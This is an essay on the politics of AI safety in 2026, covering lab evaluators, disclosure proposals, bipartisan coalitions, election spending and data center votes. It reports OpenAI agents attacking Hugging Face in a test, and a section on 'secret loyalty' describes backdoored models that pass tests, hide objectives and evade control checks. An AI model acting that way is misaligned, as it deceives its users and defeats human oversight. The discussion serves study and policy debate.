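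People who distrust one company's outlook can use another company's model. The America First Policy Institute hopes that consumers who learn of a slant will "vote with their feet". They lose little by switching, because users prefer the best model to the tenth best only about six times out of ten, according to Sanders and Schneier. Some people switch for political reasons. Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295 percent the day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026), though the percentage alone doesn't show how many users left.

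Letting people choose among competing chatbots addresses the fear that a few companies will decide what everyone reads, but only if the chatbots really differ. Even Gab's self-described conservative model leaned left in The Washington Post's test. A company could instead offer several viewpoints within one chatbot, but that might leave users with a model that tells them what they already believe, as models tend to do when they have a user's party affiliation.

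Letting people choose the model they prefer does not work for catastrophic risks. Someone who picks a model with different views on taxes mainly affects what they themselves read, but someone who picks a model that will help spread a virus puts other people in danger. This is another reason to keep rules about political content separate from rules about catastrophic risks. A company could let users choose its model's tone on abortion but not its limits on weapons.

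### The America First Policy Institute's disclosure plan

The institute is a useful guide to what conservatives who distrust AI companies might accept, because it backed the Pentagon against Anthropic in court. Its analysts Matthew Burtell and Yusuf Mahmood published their plan in March 2026. They want Congress to require the largest or most advanced developers to publish:

- a "system specification" of the values and behavior they train for, including changes made in post-training;
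- a safety plan that names the risks they have found, including risks to children, and how well their safeguards work;
- the methods and results of their tests, covering political neutrality, child safety and deliberate attempts to make the model fail;
- critical security incidents, without trade secrets.

Congress would also protect employees who report violations to the government, and might give them a share of any penalty, as securities law does.

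The plan would leave the choice of values to the companies. The institute argues that government should not dictate where they set "the ideological dial", but that Americans deserve to know where it is. Burtell and Mahmood expect customers and courts to hold the companies accountable. If every company published its safeguards, an injured person could show that one company's fell below normal industry practice. They give the example of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. According to his family's lawsuit, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and the company took no further action. The public learned this only because lawyers obtained the information.

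Much of this resembles California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The institute's main addition is disclosure of values, which answers the complaint about hidden politics. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can therefore support much the same rules as Anthropic does, for different reasons.

The institute warns that AI must not shape public opinion "without public consent". Disclosure improves the procedure but falls short of consent, because people who object can only stop being customers.

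Companies would also write their own disclosures, which skeptics may not believe. The institute cites an April 2025 exchange in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI steer its model toward "better policies" on trade, and Altman replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". The institute takes this as evidence of deliberate bias, though it reads more like a joke. Publishing a specification would not settle whether OpenAI had biased the model, because someone would have to check how the company actually trained it.

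### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators about the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents evaluators as a substitute for full publication, since they can see the secret material and publish their conclusions. The arrangements announced by mid-November differ a good deal. The table draws on the companies' and evaluators' announcements, including OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

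| Lab | Evaluator | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people on site, who assess risks and publish the results |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Attempts to make models misbehave, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, who investigate whether models subvert their developer's controls |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly a test of its monitoring |
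| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks spent checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study of models' inner workings during training |

METR's staff at Anthropic have company equipment and access to its internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) but cannot veto their conclusions.

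OpenAI gives its evaluators less access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

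Apollo did obtain an important protection, which is that OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavorable. OpenAI may still ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow Apollo to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

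This remedy addresses the suspicion that companies lie about their models, and one early result suggests it can work. On November 5, three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development considerably. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the pace was twice the previous year's. The finding was embarrassing for Amodei, who had called for a slowdown. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors may have thought the finding was good news. METR has therefore not yet faced the hardest test of its independence, which is whether it would publish a finding that would cost its host a lot of money.

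Evaluators also cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the labs' decisions.

### Who picks the evaluators and who pays them

Conservative media attacked METR within days of Amodei's September essay. In the New York Post article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, Barrabi (2026) described METR's staff as "woke elitists" with roots in effective altruism. In *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, the pro-Trump commentator Gunther Eagleman (2026) complained that Silicon Valley did not want Congress or voters in charge of AI, and that METR was "the same circle grading its own homework".

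Amodei's essay named METR only as an example of a suitable evaluator. Opinions about borders or pronouns have no bearing on whether a model broke out of a test, but personal ties do matter. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Curi (2026) also reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. METR replies that it takes no money from the leading labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. People in the field also say that the field has always been small and that former lab employees know best how to test a model.

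METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

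Critics who are not conservative make these complaints too. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", traced the money and careers behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organizations. In many cases, he found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected oil companies. The forum has a written standard for independence, but he argues that it misses recent employment and pending job offers and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from going easy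 on a lab in the hope of being invited back.

None of this shows that METR has biased a finding. But Bak-Coleman's argument is also about how conflicts of interest look, and METR accepts that this matters. It tells its staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all their conflicts would have materially less trust in the assessment. A conservative who is already suspicious of effective altruists probably would.

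For now, the labs pick their evaluators, and OpenAI has also published its own priorities and principles for the work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Funding is just as awkward. METR relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August. Accenture, a consulting firm, has no association with effective altruism, but Anthropic pays for its work, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said the money should come from a common pool or the government, neither of which yet exists for this purpose. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role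 looks much like contract work.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these arrangements can change what auditors report. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms tended to report readings just under the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Lenient AI evaluators would be harder to catch, because their work involves nothing as simple to check as a smokestack reading. But paying evaluators through a levy on the labs and assigning them at random would remove their incentive to please a particular company.

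If a lab picked its evaluator at random from twelve like-minded organizations, the evaluator would still share their views. American elections handle a similar problem by letting each party send its own observers to watch the count. The observers don't have to be neutral, because each has a motive to report what the others might ignore. A lab could likewise let its critics nominate a qualified evaluator, perhaps someone the America First Policy Institute trusts, to work alongside an existing evaluator such as METR. Qualified critics may be hard to find, and the lab would have to trust them with confidential information.

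### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it gave no details. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

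The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers also said they feared the way the company had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

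Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a system safer. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the three shared. Whoever is right, people who saw colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an evaluator will be more careful about what they tell the next one. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced an arrangement that restricts such conversations.

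The episode can also confirm opposite suspicions. Someone who thinks OpenAI puts profit first will see the company silencing critics, while someone who thinks evaluators and safety staff belong to one clique may see insiders passing secrets to their friends. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help by letting a court or an agency examine the facts. But the America First Policy Institute's version covers reports to federal departments and state authorities, so as written it would not protect an employee who talked to METR, a private organization.

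### Limits set by law

Setting safety limits by law is the strongest answer to people who ask who gave a company the right to decide. Voters choose the legislators, the limits bind every company, and courts can review how officials apply them. Sanders and Schneier conclude from the Pentagon dispute that a public that objects to AI surveillance should get its legislators to restrict it instead of relying on "one corporate hero". The public seems open to legal limits. According to the Atlantic Council, 80 percent of American adults want the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows.

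Legislators could also fix some of the other remedies by giving evaluators access that no company can revoke, paying them from a common fund and letting a regulator act on what they find. Evaluators would then have the government backing that Karpf thinks makes bank supervisors effective.

But writing the limits into law doesn't remove the fear of regulatory capture, and may strengthen it if the labs help draft the law. It also shifts some of the distrust from companies to officials, whom Republicans would probably trust less under a Democratic president. A narrow law with fixed thresholds and an expiry date would give a hostile administration less power to misuse than a broad law would.

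Congress is slow, so companies will have to set some limits themselves in the meantime. They can make these limits easier to defend by tying them to existing law. Making a biological weapon is a crime, and most Republicans think the Constitution forbids monitoring Americans with AI without a warrant. A company that refuses to help with either can say the public has already decided the matter through its institutions. It can't say this about a limit on autonomous weapons, because Congress hasn't settled that question.

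### A model secretly loyal to its maker

Fear of AI's builders and fear of losing control of AI both apply to what researchers call a secret loyalty. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a company's leader, or a few insiders, could train a model to advance their own interests while it appeared to serve everyone else. The model might pass every public test and then favor its maker when a government used it to investigate the company or to write military software. Conservatives would see a builder's motives hidden in a product, and safety researchers would see a control failure, because the users, the government and perhaps most of the company's staff could not correct a system whose real aims they did not know. The government's lawyer in the Anthropic case raised a milder version of this concern when he warned of a hidden "corporate moral judgment".

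No one has shown that any company has done this, but experiments suggest that parts of it are feasible. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only question the model, as an ordinary customer would, did not.

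Published rules would not reveal a model's secret loyalty, and customers could not avoid a slant they were unable to detect. Finding a secret loyalty would take the deep access that OpenAI has so far limited. Even that access may not be enough if evaluators test for the wrong thing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes tests of whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. These might catch a loyalty that a few employees had planted against the company's wishes. But a model that secretly served the company itself could pass, because it would have no reason to subvert the company's controls.

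Evaluators could check whether a model favors its maker by adapting the side-swapping test used for political slant. They could ask it to help investigate its maker and then a rival, or to look for flaws in each company's contracts, and compare how much it helped. They would also need records of who had changed the training data and why. An evaluator who admired the company might overlook a model's bias toward it, which is a practical reason to include one who doesn't.

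## Whether left and right can act together on AI safety

Federal AI safety limits will need some Republican votes to become law. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

Left and right have already worked together on AI, mostly to block proposals. Members of a coalition can oppose a law for different reasons, but to pass one they must agree on what it requires, who enforces it and whom it covers, and each of those decisions can drive some of them away.

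### Blocking a law and writing one

According to Quartz, a proposed ban on state AI rules failed twice in five months in 2025, a year when large technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months. The Senate rejected the ban 99–1, and Republican leaders later dropped the idea from the defense bill. The coalition against it, which included Bannon, Blackburn, Sanders and the Republican governors, never had to agree on which state laws it preferred, because defeating the ban left Texas free to punish intentional misuse and California free to require disclosure.

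The sponsors of a federal rule on dangerous models would have to decide how powerful a model must be before the rule applies, whether an agency can stop a model's release, and whether states may go further. Hawley's testing bill settles the first two questions but has not had a vote. The bipartisan House draft addresses the third by barring states from regulating model development for three years, which many of the senators who protected state laws would find hard to accept.

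Congress has passed an AI rule with support from both parties when the harm was narrow and easy to recognize, as in the Take It Down Act, which covers nonconsensual intimate images. It has passed nothing comparable on loss of control over AI. New York's RAISE Act comes closest to a counterexample, since most Republicans in the state senate supported it. But Democrats had enough votes there to pass it alone, so the two parties never had to bargain over the text. The governor later weakened the bill.

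Members of Congress may be closer on safety than this record suggests. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to score every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Similar averages can hide a good deal of disagreement, though, because a party with members as far apart as Hawley and Cruz will average somewhere in the middle.

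### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

The most visible attempt at an alliance came on September 15, 2026, when Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organized the event after publishing 33 principles in March, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies must be accountable for it. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists speakers and guests including clergy from several denominations, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

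At a summit in Washington, D.C., Sanders told the audience that regulating AI "is as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Both opposed the technology companies, but their proposals were far apart, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026).

Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, giving the party no chips or access to American technology, before dealing with AI at home. Sanders also planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence with Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing", while Bannon was looking to Trump to act.

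The two China policies are less contradictory than they seem. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting the technology that it and its allies sold there. Export controls could also make a pause easier for the United States to accept, because China would be less likely to catch up and overtake it if China were further behind. But China's leaders would probably demand access to chips in exchange for signing a treaty, and Sanders and Bannon would then have to choose between the treaty and the export controls.

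House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that weekend that companies should be responsible for policing safety. He did schedule a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which dealt with data centers' effect on electricity bills.

### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute had brought some of the same people together in October 2025 with its call to ban superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public wanted it. Bannon's fellow signers on the right included Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster with a large following. They signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The best-known signers on the right were media figures who can sway an audience, rather than legislators.

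The statement is a single sentence of about thirty words, and its brevity helped attract such a range of signers. Although it calls for a ban, which sounds like a rule, it commits them to little more than a blocking coalition does. It does not specify how to tell whether a company is building superintelligence, who decides that scientists agree, or how to measure public support. Enforcing the ban would require inspectors with access to the labs and the power to shut down a training run. Beck's audience would have good reason to ask who appoints the inspectors, and a ban that applied only in America would face Johnson's objection about China.

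The statement still has some use. A Republican who wants to vote for a safety bill can point to Bannon and Beck as evidence that the cause does not belong to the left. That political cover matters when the president calls fear of AI a hoax, but the statement includes no guidance on which bill to support.

### Anthropic's money and Republican voters

Safety advocates have also tried to win over Republicans with money. The main group, Public First Action, is a nonprofit led by two former congressmen, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart. It works with super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans, and another, Jobs and Democracy, supports Democrats.

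Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that Public First Action announced the project in July 2026 to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. The group's Republican super PAC was running low on money. Its balance fell from about $1.3 million at the end of March to nearly $315,000 at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

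Much of the money comes from Anthropic, the company that conservatives attack most. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) identified Anthropic as Public First Action's only disclosed donor, with a gift of $20 million. Gage reports that by November the company had given $40 million, and that Amodei and some Anthropic researchers had also given to the super PACs. Federal election law does not require the nonprofit to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much it raised from people with no tie to an AI lab.

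The funding adds to the suspicion of regulatory capture. It also means that a Republican candidate who accepts the network's support risks being linked to a company that Trump has called "radical left". The project's message is tied to the same company, however conservative the message is.

Micah Lasher, a Democrat, is the clearest example of a politician using AI donors' election spending against them. In June, Public First spent about $15 million to support his opponent Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in the primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, the tech right's main election fund, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Lasher won, and in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," as quoted by Fortune (2026), which put total spending at $27 million.

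Lasher simplified a little, since Leading the Future's largest donors are individuals: Marc Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. But voters are unlikely to care about the difference between OpenAI and its president. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Public First's candidate lost to someone who shared much of his position and could say that no AI company had paid for it.

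### What each side spent

Gage's field guide, which summarizes the results, comes from an advocacy group, the Higher Ground Institute, and relies on the publication Transformer's tracker of federal filings. According to the guide, AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million as of November 6. Groups that want stronger safeguards accounted for $44.4 million of that, considerably more than the tech right's $27.9 million.

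Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a separate tracker run by the writer Molly White. The trackers probably differ in which groups and payments they include. Gage's figure for the tech right looks low, because Leading the Future's network had already spent $23.5 million by late June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and Stan reports about $10 million more in the general election. The combined total would be about $33 million, still less than the safety side's, though a third of the safety side's money went to Bores.

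Estimates for a single race vary even more. Darline Graham, a Republican, lost South Carolina's Senate race after receiving more AI money than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Gage's figure, based on the filings, is $3.2 million, while figures in news reports range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Final reports to the Federal Election Commission were due on December 3 and should narrow the gap.

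### Which Republicans lost

The sources agree much more on who won. The table lists Republicans whom AI groups supported in notable races, including some backed by Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage counts as an ally of the tech right. The table names only the backer where the amount is uncertain or unreported.

| Republican | Race | Backer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas, 35th District | Public First | Lost |
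| Alex Mealer | Texas, 9th District | Public First | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama, 2nd District | Public First ($960,000) | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Florida, 25th District | Public First | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | Public First ($263,000) | Won |
| Darline Graham | South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint | Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future ($590,000) | Lost |
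| Laurie Buckhout | North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future ($509,000) | Lost |
| Susan Collins | Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future ($810,000) | Lost |
| Mike Rogers | Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future (about $1 million) | Lost |
| Ashley Hinson | Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future ($171,000) | Lost |

Four of the five Republicans backed by safety money lost. Gage concludes that the bet on Republicans who share populist worries about Big Tech "did not pay off this year". That is true of November, but White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, notes that Public First spent its money for Marques and Ricketts on their primaries, which both men won. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that the network also supported Mealer and De La Cruz in their primaries, where both reached runoffs.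 Primaries are the better test of whether Republican voters will accept a candidate backed by safety money, and the network did fairly well in them.

The Florida race shows that AI political spending follows party lines only loosely. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican Public First supported. Public First also opposed some Republicans, spending $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado congressman who lost to a Democrat. To win Republicans' trust, Public First will have to explain that spending to Evans's colleagues.

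### Why the money's effect is hard to judge

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. When a party loses that many seats, most of its candidates in close races lose regardless of who pays for their advertisements, as the table suggests. Marques lost in a district that had been redrawn to favor Republicans, and the loss can be explained without a theory about AI.

The same problem affects the election's most impressive record. Two groups on the left, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to defeat candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, though this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the effect of the wave.

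Newsweek scored 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication as AI boosters. Without the same figure for those who won, it is hard to tell whether boosters were more likely to lose. Republicans in swing districts may also have differed from their colleagues in ways unrelated to AI.

Success rates can also mislead in the other direction, because a fund can raise its rate by backing candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main fund. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, yet it could advertise a success rate of about 92 percent. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats.

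A better method would compare each backed candidate with similar candidates in similar districts who received no AI money, to see whether the backed ones did better than the national swing predicted. With only five Republicans on the safety side, even a careful comparison would show little. The funds also chose whom to support, perhaps based on how well they already expected those candidates to do.

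AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races, and Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the slogan "Data Center Darline". But the exit poll question combined AI with data centers, so the answers could reflect concern about electricity prices as easily as fear of losing control of AI.

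### Data centers on the ballot

Local ballot measures avoid some of this difficulty because people voted on the issue instead of a candidate. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centers, and all but one went against the industry, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Some Ohio towns, such as Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while others, including Urbana, Piqua and Upper Sandusky, banned data centers outright.

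Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a Fortune count of 45 measures rather than 41. In both counts, the only exception is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, where roughly three-quarters of voters rejected limits on large industrial projects.

Republicans must have supported many of these measures. Urbana, Piqua and Upper Sandusky are all in counties that Trump carried by more than two to one in 2024, and even in a good year for Democrats, a data center ban could hardly pass there without Trump voters. In national polls, Republicans support limits on data centers much less than Democrats do, but a question about the whole country is different from a question about a data center near one's home.

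The blocking coalition is most effective in these local votes. A resident worried about the water supply, another who dislikes Big Tech and a third who fears superintelligence can all vote for the same ban without agreeing about AI, and the area it covers is small enough for them to win. But the ban places no requirements on the labs. OpenAI could still have run the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face even if it had lost all 41 votes.

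The votes may still help safety advocates indirectly, by convincing Republican politicians that siding with the industry is risky. They could equally persuade those politicians that protecting people from higher electricity bills is enough.

### What moved conservatives in the message tests

Engagious, a research firm that tests political messages, looked for arguments about AI risk that appeal to both conservatives and liberals. It held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how much they like each line.

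Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round of tests, participants in all four audiences supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. They were harder to convince that a catastrophe was plausible. The script's main evidence was warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this evidence fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

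By the second round, details of the Hugging Face attack had come out. Engagious dropped the three executives and described the attack instead. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed real to them, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

The result makes sense because a conservative who thinks AI companies profit from alarm has a reason to discount Amodei's warnings but no similar reason to discount an attack that happened. It also fits with Republicans' relatively high trust in AI companies, because someone who expects OpenAI to handle its products responsibly may see little need to fear them.

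The test cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the executives and how much from adding the attack. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. It published no scores or number of participants, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to hear the executives' warnings, the attack, both or neither, with the rest of the script unchanged.

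The policies in the second script were Energy Department tests of AI systems, reports of serious incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to act if Congress does not, and more local say over data centers. Liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

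Some conservative men raised the tech right's objection that China would not restrain itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which puts them nearer to Sanders than to Bannon on that point. Engagious also tested a script that promised great gains in health, food and prosperity, and participants did not believe much of it. A script written by the industry's own advertisers might have been more persuasive.

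### The price of conservative allies

Safety advocates could seek conservative support by adopting the developer-ideology frame and telling Republicans that progressive engineers are building a machine to rule them. Some conservatives who ignore talk of misaligned goals might listen to that. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would increase their support for safety rules, and there are good reasons to doubt it would.

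An AI company can respond to the charge of political bias without making its models any safer. It can hire conservatives, loosen its rules on political speech and praise the president. For people who think the danger comes from the developers' beliefs, these steps would solve the problem, but the company's agents would be no easier to control than before.

The frame would also discredit people whom the advocates need. The staff who train models to refuse help with weapons, and the evaluators who test models for deception, mostly come from circles that conservative media call woke. Advocates who had taught Republicans to distrust those people would struggle to persuade Republicans to believe METR's next report. Officials could treat any safety limit as ideology, as Hegseth did with Anthropic's limits. Democrats would have little reason to stay in a coalition that describes them as the threat.

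Advocates can instead complain that a few companies hold too much power and answer to nobody, as Sanders and Bannon both did from the same stage. This complaint is compatible with laboratory safety work, since outside inspection is useful whatever the engineers' politics. Engagious's successful script took this approach, blaming companies for failing to take safety seriously without mentioning their politics.

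Groups on the left can make a coalition harder too. Guardrails Alliance told reporters it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", and Gage describes these groups' wider aim as making Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. That may be a sound way to win elections, but it would also give Republicans a partisan reason to side with the industry, even though their voters have so far wanted much the same protections as Democrats.

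Other critics on the left think safety advocates are too unwilling to give anything up. Jeff Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes corporate influence on government. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) compares the extinction that advocates fear to cancer, whose patients accept losing their hair to chemotherapy, and to a fire that can be contained only by knocking down part of the building. He argues that people who believe humanity might die should accept sacrifices "from their optimal preferences" to prevent it. If they hold out for precise, well-designed rules that leave the rest of the industry free to grow, he doubts they mean what they say.

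The criticism has some merit. Advocates accepted heavily weakened laws in California and New York, and the best-funded safety network depends on a company that is racing to build the technology. A progressive could add that money spent on Republican candidates helps a party whose leader calls the danger a hoax.

But chemotherapy is worth its side effects only because it attacks the cancer. A moratorium on data centers in Ohio might slow AI a little, or it might just move the construction to Texas. An advocate can doubt that it would help and still believe that AI is dangerous. Accepting a weak law can also be a sacrifice, if the alternative is no law.

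Hauser's argument is also a reason for progressives to work with the right. If extinction is a real possibility, then sharing a platform with Bannon, as Sanders has already done, or voting for a bill that carries Hawley's name is a small concession.
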